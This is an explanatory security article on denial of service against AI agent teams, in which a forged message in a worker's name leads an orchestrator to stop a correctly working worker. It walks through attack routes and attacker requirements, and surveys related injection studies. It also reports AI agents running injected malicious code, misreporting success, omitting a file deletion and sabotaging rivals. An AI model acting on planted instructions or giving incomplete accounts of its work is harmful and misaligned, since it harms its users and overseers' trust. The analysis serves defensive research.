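# Denial of service by prompt injection in AI agent teams: forged worker messages and wrongful termination

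## How an agent team exchanges messages and stops its workers

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a goal over many steps. It reads material from its surroundings, tracks what has happened, makes plans, and acts by using software tools or messaging other agents. This definition roughly follows Chu's (2026) *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*. In an agent team, several agents share one job. The orchestrator divides the task, assigns the parts to other agents, reads their reports and can stop them. These other agents are workers, which many products call subagents. In March 2026, the software developer Willison (2026) noted that coding agents widely supported this arrangement.

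In denial of service by prompt injection, an attacker plants a forged message that seems to come from a worker in an agent team, and the orchestrator stops a worker that was behaving correctly.

Orchestrators and workers are language models, which only take in and produce text. To act, they rely on the harness, the ordinary software around the models. When a model's output contains a request in an agreed format (a "tool call"), the harness runs the tool and returns the result as text. Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* (2026), an article on the design of the company's coding product Claude Code, describes the model as acting "completely through tool calling". Starting and stopping other agents are also tool calls, so an orchestrator stops a worker by writing a request that the harness carries out.

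A model's context is all the text available to it when it decides what to do next. For an orchestrator, this includes the user's request, the harness's standing instructions, the orchestrator's own earlier output, and every tool result and worker report so far. Apart from what it learned in training, the model has no other information. Each worker has its own context, which is much of the reason for using workers. Anthropic recommends them for side tasks that would otherwise fill the main conversation with search results, logs and file contents. The worker reads that material and sends back a summary, so the orchestrator knows little about how the worker arrived at it.

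### One cycle of work

OpenAI illustrates its agent-building service with an example in which an orchestrator summarises two software releases for customers. The orchestrator creates two workers, gives each the notes for one release, waits for both, and combines their findings. The harness gives the orchestrator tools to create, message, wait for and interrupt workers. By default, up to six workers can run at once. Claude Code allows twenty, and its workers can start workers of their own, down to three layers below the main conversation.

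A new worker usually starts with little context. In Claude Code it gets its own standing instructions, a task message from the orchestrator, the project's instruction files and a snapshot of the code's state. It does not get the user's conversation or the files the orchestrator has already read. It then works in a loop, calling a tool, reading the result and deciding on the next call. Web pages, documents and command output accumulate in its context, and some of this text comes from strangers. When the worker decides the job is done, it writes a report, which the harness delivers.

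The orchestrator may then accept the report and move on, send the worker a follow-up question, give the job to another worker, or stop a worker that seems to have gone wrong. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of information that agents exchange. Data is the content of the work, such as the list of changes in a release. Metadata describes how the work is going, and includes status reports, error messages and progress updates. For example, a message that a file would not open is metadata. It adds nothing to the summary the user asked for, but it can change which agent the orchestrator calls next. Some teams run their agents in a fixed order and leave less to this kind of judgement. A central orchestrator uses metadata to direct the whole job, which allows the team to recover from errors nobody planned for.

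### How a report reaches the orchestrator

Claude Code delivers a worker's report to the orchestrator in one of two ways. If the orchestrator waits for the worker, the report comes back as the result of the tool call that started the worker. More often, the worker runs in the background and the report arrives some turns later in a completion notification. The harness marks this notification as an automated event so that the model doesn't mistake it for a user message.

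The harness scans each final report before the orchestrator reads it. Anthropic explains that a worker may have read files, web pages or command output that the user never reviewed, and such text can carry instructions aimed at the main conversation. If a passage imitates Claude Code's own output, such as a tag the harness uses for reminders, the scan inserts a backslash so that the imitation reads as ordinary text. For some patterns, including any mention of settings that switch off permission checks, it also adds a warning line at the top. The scan never deletes or rewords anything, and it doesn't try to judge whether the text is malicious. A report returned as a worker's result also gets a header stating that any instructions or claims of approval inside it are the worker's words and carry no authority from the user.

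These measures deal mainly with one confusion, between the user or the harness on one side and a worker on the other. They do much less to separate a worker's own findings from a sentence that the worker copied off a web page. Both arrive in the same report, under the same header. (Message authentication, a check by software on who sent a message, has the same limit: it covers the sender and not where the sender got the words.)

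Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes another, looser arrangement in Claude Code, which is experimental and off by default. Each worker is a full session, and workers can message one another by name as well as the orchestrator. Every agent has a mailbox, a file on the user's computer, and the harness delivers any valid messages in it. When a worker finishes, the orchestrator automatically receives a notice with the final answer, or with the error text if the worker's turn ended on an API error. The harness identifies each message to the receiving agent as coming from another Claude session, not from the user.

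According to Anthropic, when one Claude Code session sends a message to another, the receiving model reads it between tool calls, so the message does not interrupt a running tool. An orchestrator may therefore be in the middle of another task when a report of a problem enters its context.

### Cancelling, closing and letting expire

In Claude Code, the orchestrator can cancel a worker, interrupting its work in progress, with a tool named TaskStop, which accepts the worker's name or ID. Anthropic's *Tools reference* lists TaskStop among the tools that need no permission, so the orchestrator can use it without the harness first asking the user. OpenAI's interrupt tool does a similar job. An application built on OpenAI's service can also cancel the current turn (one cycle of work) of a whole session, and the session and its earlier work remain available.

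In Claude Code's teams, the orchestrator can also send a worker a shutdown request. The worker can agree and exit, or refuse and explain why. The option to refuse is very useful when the worker is doing its job properly. Even a worker that agrees first finishes its current request or tool call, which can take a while.

Closing is for workers that are no longer needed. According to OpenAI's *Subagents*, users of its coding agent, Codex, can ask it to stop a running worker or close completed threads (a thread is one agent's conversation). Anthropic's hosted service keeps a worker's thread open for follow-up questions until someone archives it, according to Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration*. Deletion is the most final option because OpenAI removes a deleted session from its service altogether. OpenAI advises developers who want to keep the conversation to cancel the active turn instead.

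A worker can also stop because it has reached a limit on turns or spending. Claude Code lets a developer cap the number of turns a worker may take. At the cap, the harness returns the worker's output so far, marked as partial, and the orchestrator can resume the worker to get the rest. In Anthropic's hosted service, the orchestrator can write a program that runs many agents. The run pauses when the session reaches its budget and resumes when someone raises the budget.

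In Claude Code, whether the orchestrator can restart a cancelled worker by messaging it depends on who cancelled it. If the orchestrator did, a message sent after the old run has exited restarts the worker. If the user did, the harness rejects the message and returns a notice that the worker was cancelled.

### What a stop costs

When a worker is stopped, the first loss is whatever it had found but not yet reported. According to Anthropic, an orchestrator in Claude Code receives only each worker's final result, not its intermediate tool calls. If a worker is stopped fifty minutes into an hour-long investigation, most of its work is missing from the orchestrator's context.

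A cancelled worker's findings may still exist on disk. Claude Code stores each worker's transcript separately, for 30 days by default, and a resumed worker keeps its full history, including its earlier reasoning. If the orchestrator resumes the worker, often only time is lost. A replacement worker starts with an empty context and the task message, so it has to redo the reading unless the orchestrator can pass on what the first worker learned, which the orchestrator mostly does not have.

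Stopping a worker can also leave changes unfinished and end programs the worker had started. In OpenAI's service, the orchestrator and all its workers share one set of files, so when a worker stops halfway through a change, the others are left with the unfinished change. In Claude Code, a command that belongs to a foreground worker (one the orchestrator is waiting for) ends when the worker's run ends, even if it was a long test that had nearly finished. A background worker's commands keep running, possibly with no agent left to read the results.

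Stopping one worker can also hold up several others that are working properly. Claude Code's teams can keep a shared task list in which one task depends on another, and no worker can claim a task until the tasks it depends on are complete.

### Prompt injection and its payload

Prompt injection is text that an attacker plants in material a model reads, in order to change what the model does. It works because a model receives its context as a single sequence of tokens (the word fragments into which software cuts text). The user's request, the harness's instructions, a web page and a worker's report are all in that sequence. Labels mark where each begins, but the labels are tokens too. Developers train models to give some parts more weight than others, which helps, but models don't always do so.

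Programmers largely fixed a similar weakness in databases by sending commands and untrusted input through separate channels, so that the database never runs the input as a command. Language models ordinarily have only one channel. Training a model to ignore every instruction outside the user's request wouldn't work either, because an agent has to follow many of them, such as the build steps in a project's documentation or the fix that an error message often contains.

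In direct injection, the attacker types the text into the model's own input, as when a customer tells a shop's chatbot to disregard the shop's rules. In indirect injection, the attacker leaves the text in a web page, an email or a file for somebody else's agent to read, and the victim is that agent's user. Triedman and colleagues study indirect attackers, who cannot address the agents and control only some of the content the agents may come across. Agent teams offer many opportunities for indirect injection because much of a worker's job is to read unfamiliar material. The effects can also be delayed. Chu describes a planted document that an agent retrieves in a routine web search, and that corrupts the agent's long-term memory and influences an unrelated session weeks later.

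The payload is the harmful action that an injection is meant to cause, such as running code or sending out data. In one of Triedman and colleagues' attacks, a user asks a team of agents to read a file that contains a false error message followed by malicious code. The message states that the reader lacks permission and must run the file as a program to gain access. This false error is the injection. The payload is running the code, which gives the attacker control of the computer. The same false error could be used with a different payload.

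In tests on three open-source frameworks (AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT), a malicious web page got the team to run harmful code 45 to 64 per cent of the time, averaged across models. These figures are for 2025 frameworks and models, so they are a poor guide to how often the attack would work today. They also measure only whether the harmful code ran. If an agent refused to run the code but still treated the file as locked, the tests would count that as a failed attack.

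### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers usually sort harms by which of three properties they damage. Confidentiality means that only people with a right to information can access it. Integrity means that nobody changes data or a system's behaviour without authority. Availability means that the system works when its legitimate users need it. A payload that sends a user's passwords to a stranger damages confidentiality, and one that rewrites the user's files damages integrity.

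Denial of service is an attack on availability. In the most familiar case, an attacker floods a website with junk traffic so that customers can't reach it. The shop loses a day's sales even though the attacker steals and alters nothing. Delay also counts, since a service that answers hours late may be useless to the person waiting. An agent team's service is completing its task, so an attacker can deny that service by preventing or delaying completion.

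A single attack can affect more than one of these properties. Someone who sends a false evacuation order to empty a factory breaches the integrity of the factory's messages, but the harm the owner notices is that production has stopped.

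## What the attack is and three ways it can work

Suppose a company asks an agent team to move an application to a new version of a software library. Worker A researches what has changed between the versions, mostly by reading public documentation and forum posts. Worker B migrates the code one file at a time while A works, and worker C tests the code once B has finished. An attacker has written one of the forum posts that A reads and made part of it look like a message from B. A copies that part into its report. The orchestrator reads the report and stops B, even though B was working properly and never saw the post.

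Four conditions define the attack:

1. The attacker controls only text that some agent in the team reads.
2. The text passes for a message from a named worker.
3. The orchestrator stops that worker.
4. The worker was behaving correctly, and no payload ran.

The last condition excludes attacks that also cause some other harm, such as the theft of data. If the attacker forges a request to close B, the stop can fairly be called a payload, since it is the harmful action the attacker wanted. But the attacker can also forge a message that only claims B has failed, which leaves the orchestrator to decide what to do.

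### What each condition rules out

Without the first condition, the definition would include ordinary break-ins. An attacker with a stolen administrator's login can end B's process directly, without fooling a model. Taking over a worker and making it send lies is also a break-in. An attack limited to text is harder to carry out, but almost anyone can try it, since anyone can post on a forum.

The second condition separates the attack from other injections that disrupt a team. A false error report, for example, can redirect an orchestrator without pretending to come from any worker. A web page can also carry an order to stop B that claims to come from the user. *TAMAS* (2025), a set of tests for attacks on agent teams, uses the word "impersonation" for a similar attack, in which the attacker adds a phrase attributing the user's request to an authority, such as an administrator, so that the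 agents are more likely to comply. When an attacker forges a message from B, the false identity also determines which worker is harmed.

The attack fails at the third condition if the orchestrator reads the forged message and carries on, or asks B about it and accepts the answer. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026), which sets out a threat model for agent teams, lists a nearly opposite attack called "termination suppression", in which injected instructions prevent the orchestrator from ending a workflow that an attacker has already compromised. Both attacks target the orchestrator's decision whether to stop work, so a developer who guards against suppression by making the orchestrator quicker to stop workers may make wrongful termination easier.

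The fourth condition depends on what B was really doing. If B had read a malicious file and begun deleting the company's code, stopping B would be right, even if the message that prompted it was forged. If B was innocent but the same forum post also got A to send the company's code to a stranger, the company's main problem is the theft.

### Evidence from neighbouring cases

No research paper or press report seems to document an orchestrator stopping a genuine worker after an injected message. The three routes below therefore describe how this could happen, based on how agent teams work.

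*On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviews 85 papers from 2023 to 2025. It names message injection and impersonation, both of which this attack can use, as new channels of attack in multi-agent systems. About two thirds of the papers dealt with attacks on a model's inputs, such as prompt injection, while under 5 per cent dealt with weaknesses in what agents do, such as misusing their tools. A wrongful stop is a misuse of a tool, so the lack of documented cases may partly reflect where researchers have looked. A wrongful stop may also be hard to spot in a log, because it would look like a sensible precaution.

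*Beyond Single-Model Injection* reports that injections passed between agents succeeded 31 per cent of the time. This rate covers such injections in general and doesn't measure how often a worker was stopped. In one technique the paper covers, an agent sends replies long enough to push the receiver's standing instructions out of its context.

Developers' own tests also don't examine this attack directly. The prompt injection section of Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the report published with those models, covers agents that write code, use tools, operate a computer's screen and browse the web. None of its tests has an orchestrator deciding whether to stop a worker.

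Agents have shut down one another's work in experiments, though for other reasons. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes coordination failures, collusion and sabotage among groups of Claude agents. TechRadar's *Why are 'paranoid' Claude agents launching a turf war* reports on what appear to be the same experiments, in which agents killed processes and disabled rivals' accounts. Ticong's *Anthropic Claude Agents Wage Malware 'Turf War'* (2026) makes clear that these were controlled tests. According to Anthropic, agents work together efficiently when one can treat another as a tool with well-defined inputs and outputs, but do worse as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. An orchestrator and its workers are closer to the first arrangement, so sabotage between rivals is weak evidence about how an orchestrator would treat a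 worker.

### From the forum post to the orchestrator

In the example, every route begins when A opens the attacker's post. The whole post enters A's context, including the passage written in B's name. When A writes its report, it might quote the passage because it looks relevant to the job, or paraphrase it by writing that, according to B, the migration has failed. The paraphrase loses any formatting the attacker imitated, but it may be more convincing because the orchestrator can no longer see that the words came from a forum.

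The harness correctly delivers the report under A's name, and the only forgery is the message from B inside it. Claude Code's scan of worker reports would break up text that imitated the harness's own tags, but it would probably leave alone a forged message written in ordinary sentences without tags.

A forged message from B is easier to spot if A could not have heard from B. If workers report only to the orchestrator, A's report should not contain a message from B, and the orchestrator could notice that. But in Claude Code's experimental teams, workers can message each other, so A might reasonably pass on something B had told it.

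Sometimes the attacker doesn't need A. Many orchestrators can open files and web pages themselves, and one that opened the forum post would receive the forged message directly, as a tool result in its own context.

### The orchestrator believes a false report

In the simplest case, the orchestrator accepts the forged message as true. The attacker can choose what "B" reports, which affects how plausible the message is and how much damage it does.

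Suppose an attacker forges a message in which B reports that it has finished. The orchestrator therefore closes B and tells C to start testing. B had converted only part of the code, so many of C's tests fail, and the orchestrator receives a list of errors that look like B's mistakes.

This version can fail because a worker that had finished would normally have sent its result, and the orchestrator would find no result from B if it looked. The orchestrator might also accept that B had finished but not close it, in which case B would keep working and the third condition would not be met.

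A forged report of failure avoids this problem, since nobody expects a finished result from a worker that has failed. The attacker, posing as B, might report that B has lost access to the files or keeps repeating the same step. If the orchestrator started a replacement while B was still running, both could edit the same files and undo each other's changes. An orchestrator that is careful about the code will therefore stop B first, and B loses its chance to report that nothing was wrong.

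"B" could also report that it has been compromised, for instance by instructions hidden in a file. A worker could plausibly realise afterwards that it had followed a bad instruction, and developers would want it to report this. The message gives the orchestrator a reason to act quickly, and it also discourages the orchestrator from asking B, because a compromised worker's answers are unreliable. The orchestrator may also discard the files B has already converted, which makes this the most damaging of the false reports.

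Mistakes about a worker's state can happen without an attack. In *Your subagent finished — you just could not hear it*, the developer rulestack describes starting two review agents, waiting, receiving nothing and declaring them unresponsive. The problem was in how the replies reached the parent agent. This is one developer's anecdote about an accident, with no forged message, but it illustrates the dependence that the attacker exploits, because a mistaken belief about the workers' state was enough for someone to give up on them.

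### The orchestrator blames the wrong worker

An orchestrator can also recognise the forged message as malicious and still stop B. The attacker writes a request in B's name that any well-trained model should refuse, such as a request to send the company's passwords to an outside address.

The orchestrator has to decide whether the request is malicious and who made it. It correctly decides that the request is malicious and refuses it, so no passwords leave the company. But the message has B's name on it, so the orchestrator concludes that B has been compromised and stops B. This mistake of blaming a worker for text that someone else wrote is called misattribution.

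The model has therefore not followed the instruction, but the attacker has gained anyway. If the attacker asked for the passwords only to delay the migration, the request worked even though the model refused it.

A test that checks only whether a model obeyed can easily miss this result. Anthropic's system card measures robustness by how often an attacker can get a model to follow an injected instruction. On one benchmark, run by the security company Gray Swan, an attacker with fifteen attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 only 1.0 per cent of the time. The benchmark measures harmful actions such as stealing or destroying data, and for those this is a very good result. But an orchestrator that refused to send the passwords and then stopped B would count as having resisted the attack.

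An attacker who wants an agent to send out passwords usually tries to make the request look innocent, but one who wants B stopped has reason to make it blatant, because the orchestrator has to notice the request before it can blame B. Training a model to recognise malicious requests more reliably would not block this attack, and could make it work more often if the model did not also get better at working out who wrote them.

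Automatic detectors can have a similar limitation, depending on where they run. Anthropic's prompt injection probes inspect tool call results and flag content that looks like an injected instruction before the model acts on it. If a probe flags the forum post when A first opens it, the source is fairly obvious. But a probe that first flags the passage in A's report may show that the text is malicious without showing whether B, A or a stranger wrote it.

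The orchestrator might instead blame A, which delivered the passage. This suspicion is better founded, since A has read a malicious page. But if A only reported what it found there, stopping A is also a mistake. The team would lose its researcher and B would keep working, so the attacker would disrupt the job without stopping the worker it named.

### The real worker looks like the impostor

The remaining route needs two messages, the forgery and a later genuine one. The forgery changes what the orchestrator expects to hear from B but does not cause a stop when it arrives.

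Suppose the forged message reports that B has dropped the original migration plan and adopted a different one. Nothing in the message looks alarming, so the orchestrator accepts it. Twenty minutes later, B sends a real progress report that follows the original plan. Because this report conflicts with the false one the orchestrator has already accepted, it looks as though it came from an impostor or from a worker that has lost track of its task. In either case, the orchestrator may stop B as a precaution.

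Honesty doesn't help B. If the orchestrator asks about the change of plan, B will truthfully answer that it never sent such a message, but an impostor would give the same answer. The attacker could also use the forged message to warn that someone else might soon write in B's name. B's next report would then seem to confirm the warning.

B's genuine report comes from B's own session, while the forgery came inside a report from A. An orchestrator that checked how each message arrived could identify the real one and avoid terminating B, so this route depends on the orchestrator judging the messages mainly by their content.

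It also depends on how firmly the orchestrator sticks to the first account it accepted. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026), a study of how orchestrators choose which workers to trust, describes a run in which the orchestrator did so very firmly. The user asked for a summary of Python best practices from a local page, which also contained an injected instruction to delete a file. One worker fetched the page and deleted the file. A second worker, assigned to verify the first one's answer, confirmed the title, the headings and the nine requested topics, and carried out the same deletion. The orchestrator adopted both workers' responses even though the record of the run contradicted them, and it kept both workers in charge. Its final answer didn't mention the deletion, and the file stayed missing.

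In that run the orchestrator made the opposite mistake: it kept two workers that it had good reason to stop. It was also a single run, with only MiniMax-M3 as the orchestrator. The run is still relevant here because the orchestrator stuck with a response it had accepted despite evidence against it. If that response had been forged in B's name, the contradicting evidence would have been B's own report.

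### What the attacker has to know

The attacker has to place the text where an agent will read it. For the migration job, the attacker would guess that a team working on this library will look for advice online, and write a post that a search is likely to find. The attacker doesn't need to know which company will read it. Anthropic says that the same email, sent to a thousand inboxes, can compromise every agent that summarises it. A forum post about a popular library could reach many teams in the same way. Most of those teams might have no worker that matches the forged name, but the attacker would lose nothing.

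The forged message also has to identify B well enough for the orchestrator to match the description to a real worker. An exact name would be best, but developers often name workers after their roles, and a job like this one quite likely has a worker that migrates code, so "the migration worker" might be enough. Public documentation and open-source code can show an attacker how a particular product's workers usually write their reports.

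Timing is harder to control. The orchestrator has to read the message while B is still running, and the attacker can't see when that is. A long job gives the attacker more room for error than a short one.

The routes differ in how much the attacker must get right. To make the orchestrator blame B for a malicious request, the attacker needs to know little more than B's role, because the request doesn't have to fit B's progress. A false report of failure has to be believable when it arrives. It will look strange if the orchestrator received a healthy progress update from B one minute earlier. Making the real B look like an impostor is the hardest, since the forged message must be plausible enough to accept, conflict with what B will later report, and arrive before B's next message.

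The attacker does not need a password, access to the company's network or any control over the harness.

### What authority the orchestrator must have

The attack requires an orchestrator that can decide on its own to stop a worker mid-task. In a team that runs its workers in a fixed order, a forged message may spoil a result without stopping any worker.

In Claude Code it can, because the tool for cancelling a worker needs no permission from the user. In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) describe the general problem as "policy-level remote code execution", their term for an attacker who can influence a model's decisions being able to use its tools, even when the tools have no security flaw. The cancelling tool in the example works as its developers intended, stopping the worker that the orchestrator chose.

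An orchestrator that can only ask B to shut down is harder to exploit, because B can refuse and explain that it is halfway through the migration. The refusal is less useful if the orchestrator already suspects B, because a compromised worker might also refuse. If the harness requires a person to approve each stop, the attacker must also mislead that person, who may not check each request carefully. Nguyen and colleagues warn that people who receive too many approval requests start to approve them without looking, and that a team of agents produces more requests than a single agent.

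The potential damage depends on what else the orchestrator can do. If it can only stop B, the converted files remain, but if it can also restore the original code, it can erase all of B's work when it wrongly believes B was compromised.

### What the stop costs

Some invented numbers make the lost time easier to compare. Suppose B needs 10 minutes to read the code and then converts 100 files at two files a minute, which takes another 50 minutes. C's tests then take 20 minutes, so without an attack the team finishes after 80 minutes. Now suppose the orchestrator stops B after 40 minutes, when B has converted 60 files, and immediately starts a replacement that works at the same speed.

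| What happens after 40 minutes | Team finishes after | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| B continues undisturbed | 80 minutes | None |
| A replacement continues from B's 60 files | 90 minutes | 10 minutes |
| A replacement starts again from the original code | 120 minutes | 40 minutes |

If the orchestrator keeps B's files, the delay is the time the replacement needs to read the code. If it discards them, the delay is all the time B had spent on the job, so a stop near the end does the most damage. The least harmful outcome is for the orchestrator to detect its mistake and resume B with its history intact, which would limit the delay to little more than the time B was stopped.

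The table leaves out several consequences. The company pays twice for any model work that the replacement repeats. Anything that depends on C's results has to wait too. If the orchestrator treated B as finished, C may spend 20 minutes testing half-converted code, and someone then has to work out why the tests failed. If it treated B as compromised, an engineer may spend an afternoon reading B's transcript for signs of an attack that never reached B.

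Meanwhile the forum post is still online. An orchestrator that has blamed B has no particular reason to block the page, and A or another worker could open it again. The forged message also remains in the orchestrator's context as part of A's report. If the replacement has the same name or role as B, the orchestrator may connect the old message with the new worker.

Repeated stops can prevent the job from finishing. In the example, a worker that starts from the original code needs 60 minutes to migrate it. If the orchestrator stops every worker after 40 minutes and discards its files, no worker finishes. If the orchestrator keeps the files, the first replacement needs only 30 minutes to read the code and convert the last 40 files. It finishes before the next stop is due, so the attacker delays the team by 10 minutes.

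## How it differs from other attacks, and what security tests count

The closest figures for wrongful termination come from tests of four other attacks on agents, in which the attacker controls or wants something different. Each figure also depends on how the testers defined success, and under their definitions most wrongful terminations would count as failed attacks.

### False errors that end in harmful code

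Triedman and colleagues call their false-error attack control-flow hijacking, because it changes which agent acts next and what that agent does. The worker that faithfully passes the error on is what security engineers call a "confused deputy", a program tricked into using its legitimate authority for an outsider.

The experiments covered five orchestrators from the three frameworks, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash. The researchers wrote three versions of the false error and two versions of the user's request, and ran each combination ten times. They also modified the agent that runs code so that, instead of running the payload, it wrote a unique string to a file and exited. They counted an attack as successful only if the run reached that point.

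Ordinary injections, which tell an agent to do something, succeeded against these teams in 0 or 1 per cent of runs. The contrast with false errors was clearest in teams using GPT-4o. They refused 72 per cent of the time when the user asked outright for code that would give someone else control of the computer, and they never ran it. When a web page used a false error to lead them to the same kind of code, they ran it in 58 to 90 per cent of runs, depending on the orchestrator.

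These results are old, but they show that a false status message could get an orchestrator to act when a plain command could not, which is one element of wrongful termination. However, the attacker in these cases wanted the team to do something extra, whereas wrongful termination is meant to end work.

Control-flow hijacking doesn't need an orchestrator that can stop workers. In the web page test, Triedman and colleagues' attacks succeeded 58 per cent of the time against teams that call their agents in a fixed order, about as often as against other teams, because any agent with the right tool can run code.

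In several runs on Crew AI, the coding agent recognised that the code was malicious and wrote warnings into it, but reported success to the orchestrator without mentioning them. The orchestrator told the agent to run the code, and it did. If the orchestrator had received the warning, the code might never have run, but the orchestrator would have had to decide whether the file or the coding agent was to blame. The experiments recorded whether agents spotted unsafe code and whether they refused, but not whom the orchestrator held responsible.

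### Messages altered on the way

In the Agent-in-the-Middle attack, the attacker intercepts messages sent to one agent in the team and rewrites them. *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used a separate language model to do the rewriting. This model reads each message meant for the victim, judges how well its own last instruction worked and writes a new one. The attacker knows what task the team is doing, but not how the team is organised or which models it uses.

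Interception requires access to the network between the agents, which is most plausible when they run on different servers. An attacker with that access can read the traffic and correct their own mistakes as the job goes on, whereas an attacker who plants an injection in a forum post writes it once and never sees how the agents respond.

One version of the attack aims at denial of service. The altered messages might tell the victim not to help because a question is risky, and the attacker succeeds if the team's final answer is some form of "I can not assist the request". In tests by He and colleagues, teams of three to six GPT-4o agents answered biology and physics questions and wrote short programs. The researchers built the teams with two frameworks and connected the agents in four patterns. The success rate ranged from 63.8 to 99.3 per cent and exceeded 80 per cent in 23 of the 32 combinations.

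It was generally easier to make teams refuse than to make them take a specific wrong action. On the biology questions, the attacker got teams to refuse 89 to 98 per cent of the time, but to change their answers in a prescribed way only 41 to 93 per cent of the time. In a further test on the same questions, even the least persuasive wording caused refusals at least 70 per cent of the time. Halting a team's work may therefore be easier than redirecting it, though this evidence comes from an old model and an attacker with unusual access.

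Like wrongful termination, this attack targets availability, but every worker keeps running while the team refuses the user's task. The remedies also differ, because software that protects messages in transit would prevent the interception but not a forgery that A had copied into its own report.

### An agent that cannot tell it has finished

Termination poisoning has a similar name but the opposite result. The attacker plants text that convinces an agent that its task is unfinished, so the agent keeps working and spending the user's money after it already has the answer. *LoopTrap* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes ten strategies for doing this. Some supply a false progress score, some imitate a system instruction to check everything again, and some praise the agent and urge it to go further. They work because most agents decide for themselves when they have finished, based on a context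 that includes text written by strangers.

Xu and colleagues tested eight models on 60 tasks from GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing and other tools. They simulated the tools' results so that broken pages and rate limits wouldn't distort the comparison. Their main measure was the number of steps an agent took under attack divided by the number it took normally. When not tailored to the model, the ten strategies multiplied the steps by 2.33 on average. Averages for individual models ranged from 1.31 for GLM-5 to 3.50 for GPT-4o mini.

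LoopTrap itself is a program that probes a model for weaknesses and then writes text to exploit them. It raised the average to 3.57, with a peak of 25, and at least doubled the agent's steps in 86.3 per cent of model-task pairs. But it had twenty rounds for each pair, with up to three attempts per round, and used its failures to improve later attempts. An attacker with one forum post could test the attack beforehand on a copy of a popular product, but not on the victim's own agent team.

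These models included Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are much newer than the ones Triedman and colleagues used. False statements about the state of a job evidently still influenced agents built on them. A poisoned agent misjudges its own progress, while in wrongful termination the orchestrator misjudges another agent's progress.

The strategy that imitated a system instruction multiplied the number of steps by 3.58 on technology questions but by only 1.68 on mathematics, where the agent could check its answer. An orchestrator might likewise be harder to mislead about B if it could test the files B had already converted, although Xu and colleagues didn't study that.

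The two attacks can overlap in one incident. If termination poisoning traps B in a loop and the orchestrator stops B, this harms the job, but the stop is justified because B really was stuck.

### A correct answer at a ruinous price

*Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which the user gets the right answer at hundreds of times the normal cost. The attacker runs a tool that agents use through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside software. When an agent calls the tool, the tool replies that the agent has completed one stage of several and must call again, each time writing out a long list as part of the request. If the agent shortens the list, the tool requests a corrected version. It returns the genuine result only after the last stage.

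The attacker changes only the tool's descriptions and replies, so the tool still does its advertised job. An automatic search improves the wording by making small edits and building on those that work best.

Zhou and colleagues tested the attack on six models, using 464 queries from two collections of tool-use tasks. The largest increase in output was 658-fold, with Mistral Large writing an average of 57,255 tokens per query instead of its usual 87. The smallest was more than 65-fold. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent made the long chain of calls and also answered correctly. By this measure, the attack succeeded 76 to 96 per cent of the time.

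The attack also slows other users' work. When the researchers ran a harmless job on the same machines during the attack, its speed fell by about half on average. The attack therefore denies service mostly to other users, while the agent under attack finishes its task.

Someone who monitored only spending would notice this attack long before a wrongful termination. In the migration example, a replacement that starts again from the original code adds 60 minutes of work to the 40 that B had already done, so the migration costs about 1.7 times as much as it should. If the orchestrator stops B and never replaces it, the company spends less than it planned. Spending limits don't help against such a stop. In the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, they capped the damage, although the attack tended to use up the full limit.

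All the monitors that Zhou and colleagues tested flagged fewer than 3 per cent of the attacks, because the record of the run contained nothing that looked dangerous. Two were models that read the full record and judged whether the run was safe, and another check asked the agent to consider whether it should abort. The same problem applies to wrongful termination, where the record would contain a malicious-looking message and a quick response that a safety judge might well approve of.

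### The migration job under each scoring rule

The orchestrator might refuse the forged request for passwords but stop B after 40 minutes and discard its files, so that the team delivers correct code after 120 minutes instead of 80. The four experiments each defined success differently, but none of their definitions would count the stopping of B or the loss of its files.

| Experiment | What counts as a successful attack | Verdict on the migration job |
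|---|---|---|
| Triedman and colleagues | The payload would have run | Failed, because no passwords left the company |
| He and colleagues (refusal version) | The team's final answer is a refusal | Failed, because the team delivered the code |
| Xu and colleagues | The agent takes at least twice its normal number of steps | Failed, because B did less work than normal and the whole job took only 1.5 times as long |
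| Zhou and colleagues | The agent makes a long chain of calls and still answers correctly | Failed, because there was no such chain |

Each experiment's rule for counting success fits the attack its designers had in mind, so its success rate cannot be used to estimate how often wrongful termination would succeed.

### Falling scores on newer models

Results on developers' own prompt injection tests have improved a lot since 2025. Agent Red Teaming, a widely used benchmark from Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, has 19 scenarios. According to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a single attempt succeeded about 18 per cent of the time against Claude Opus 4.6, about 14 per cent against Sonnet 4.6 and 0.1 per cent against Mythos Preview. The rate for Mythos Preview stayed close to zero even when the attacker had 100 attempts.

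Later models did well too. In June 2026, Anthropic reported in its system card for Mythos 5 that the model had the best result yet on an external prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan. Digital Applied (2026), a company that reviewed the system card, highlighted a coding test in which the attacker adapted its text and had 200 attempts at each scenario. These attacks succeeded 0.41 per cent of the time against Mythos 5 and 2.09 per cent against Opus 4.8. In September, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on an external benchmark for indirect injection.

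With scores this low, an agent team built on a current model would probably resist many of the attacks that worked in 2025. But none of these tests repeats the experiments on teams, so the size of the improvement for teams is unknown. Even a 0.1 per cent chance that a team obeys a forum post would give the attacker about one success if 1,000 teams read it.

The larger difficulty is how tests define success. *Prompt Injection Robustness* describes an injection as hidden instructions that cause an agent "to interpret them as legitimate user commands". A forged message in which B reports that it has lost access to its files gives no command. The orchestrator can believe the message and stop B without mistaking anything for a user's instruction. A benchmark that follows this definition has no obvious way to count such a case.

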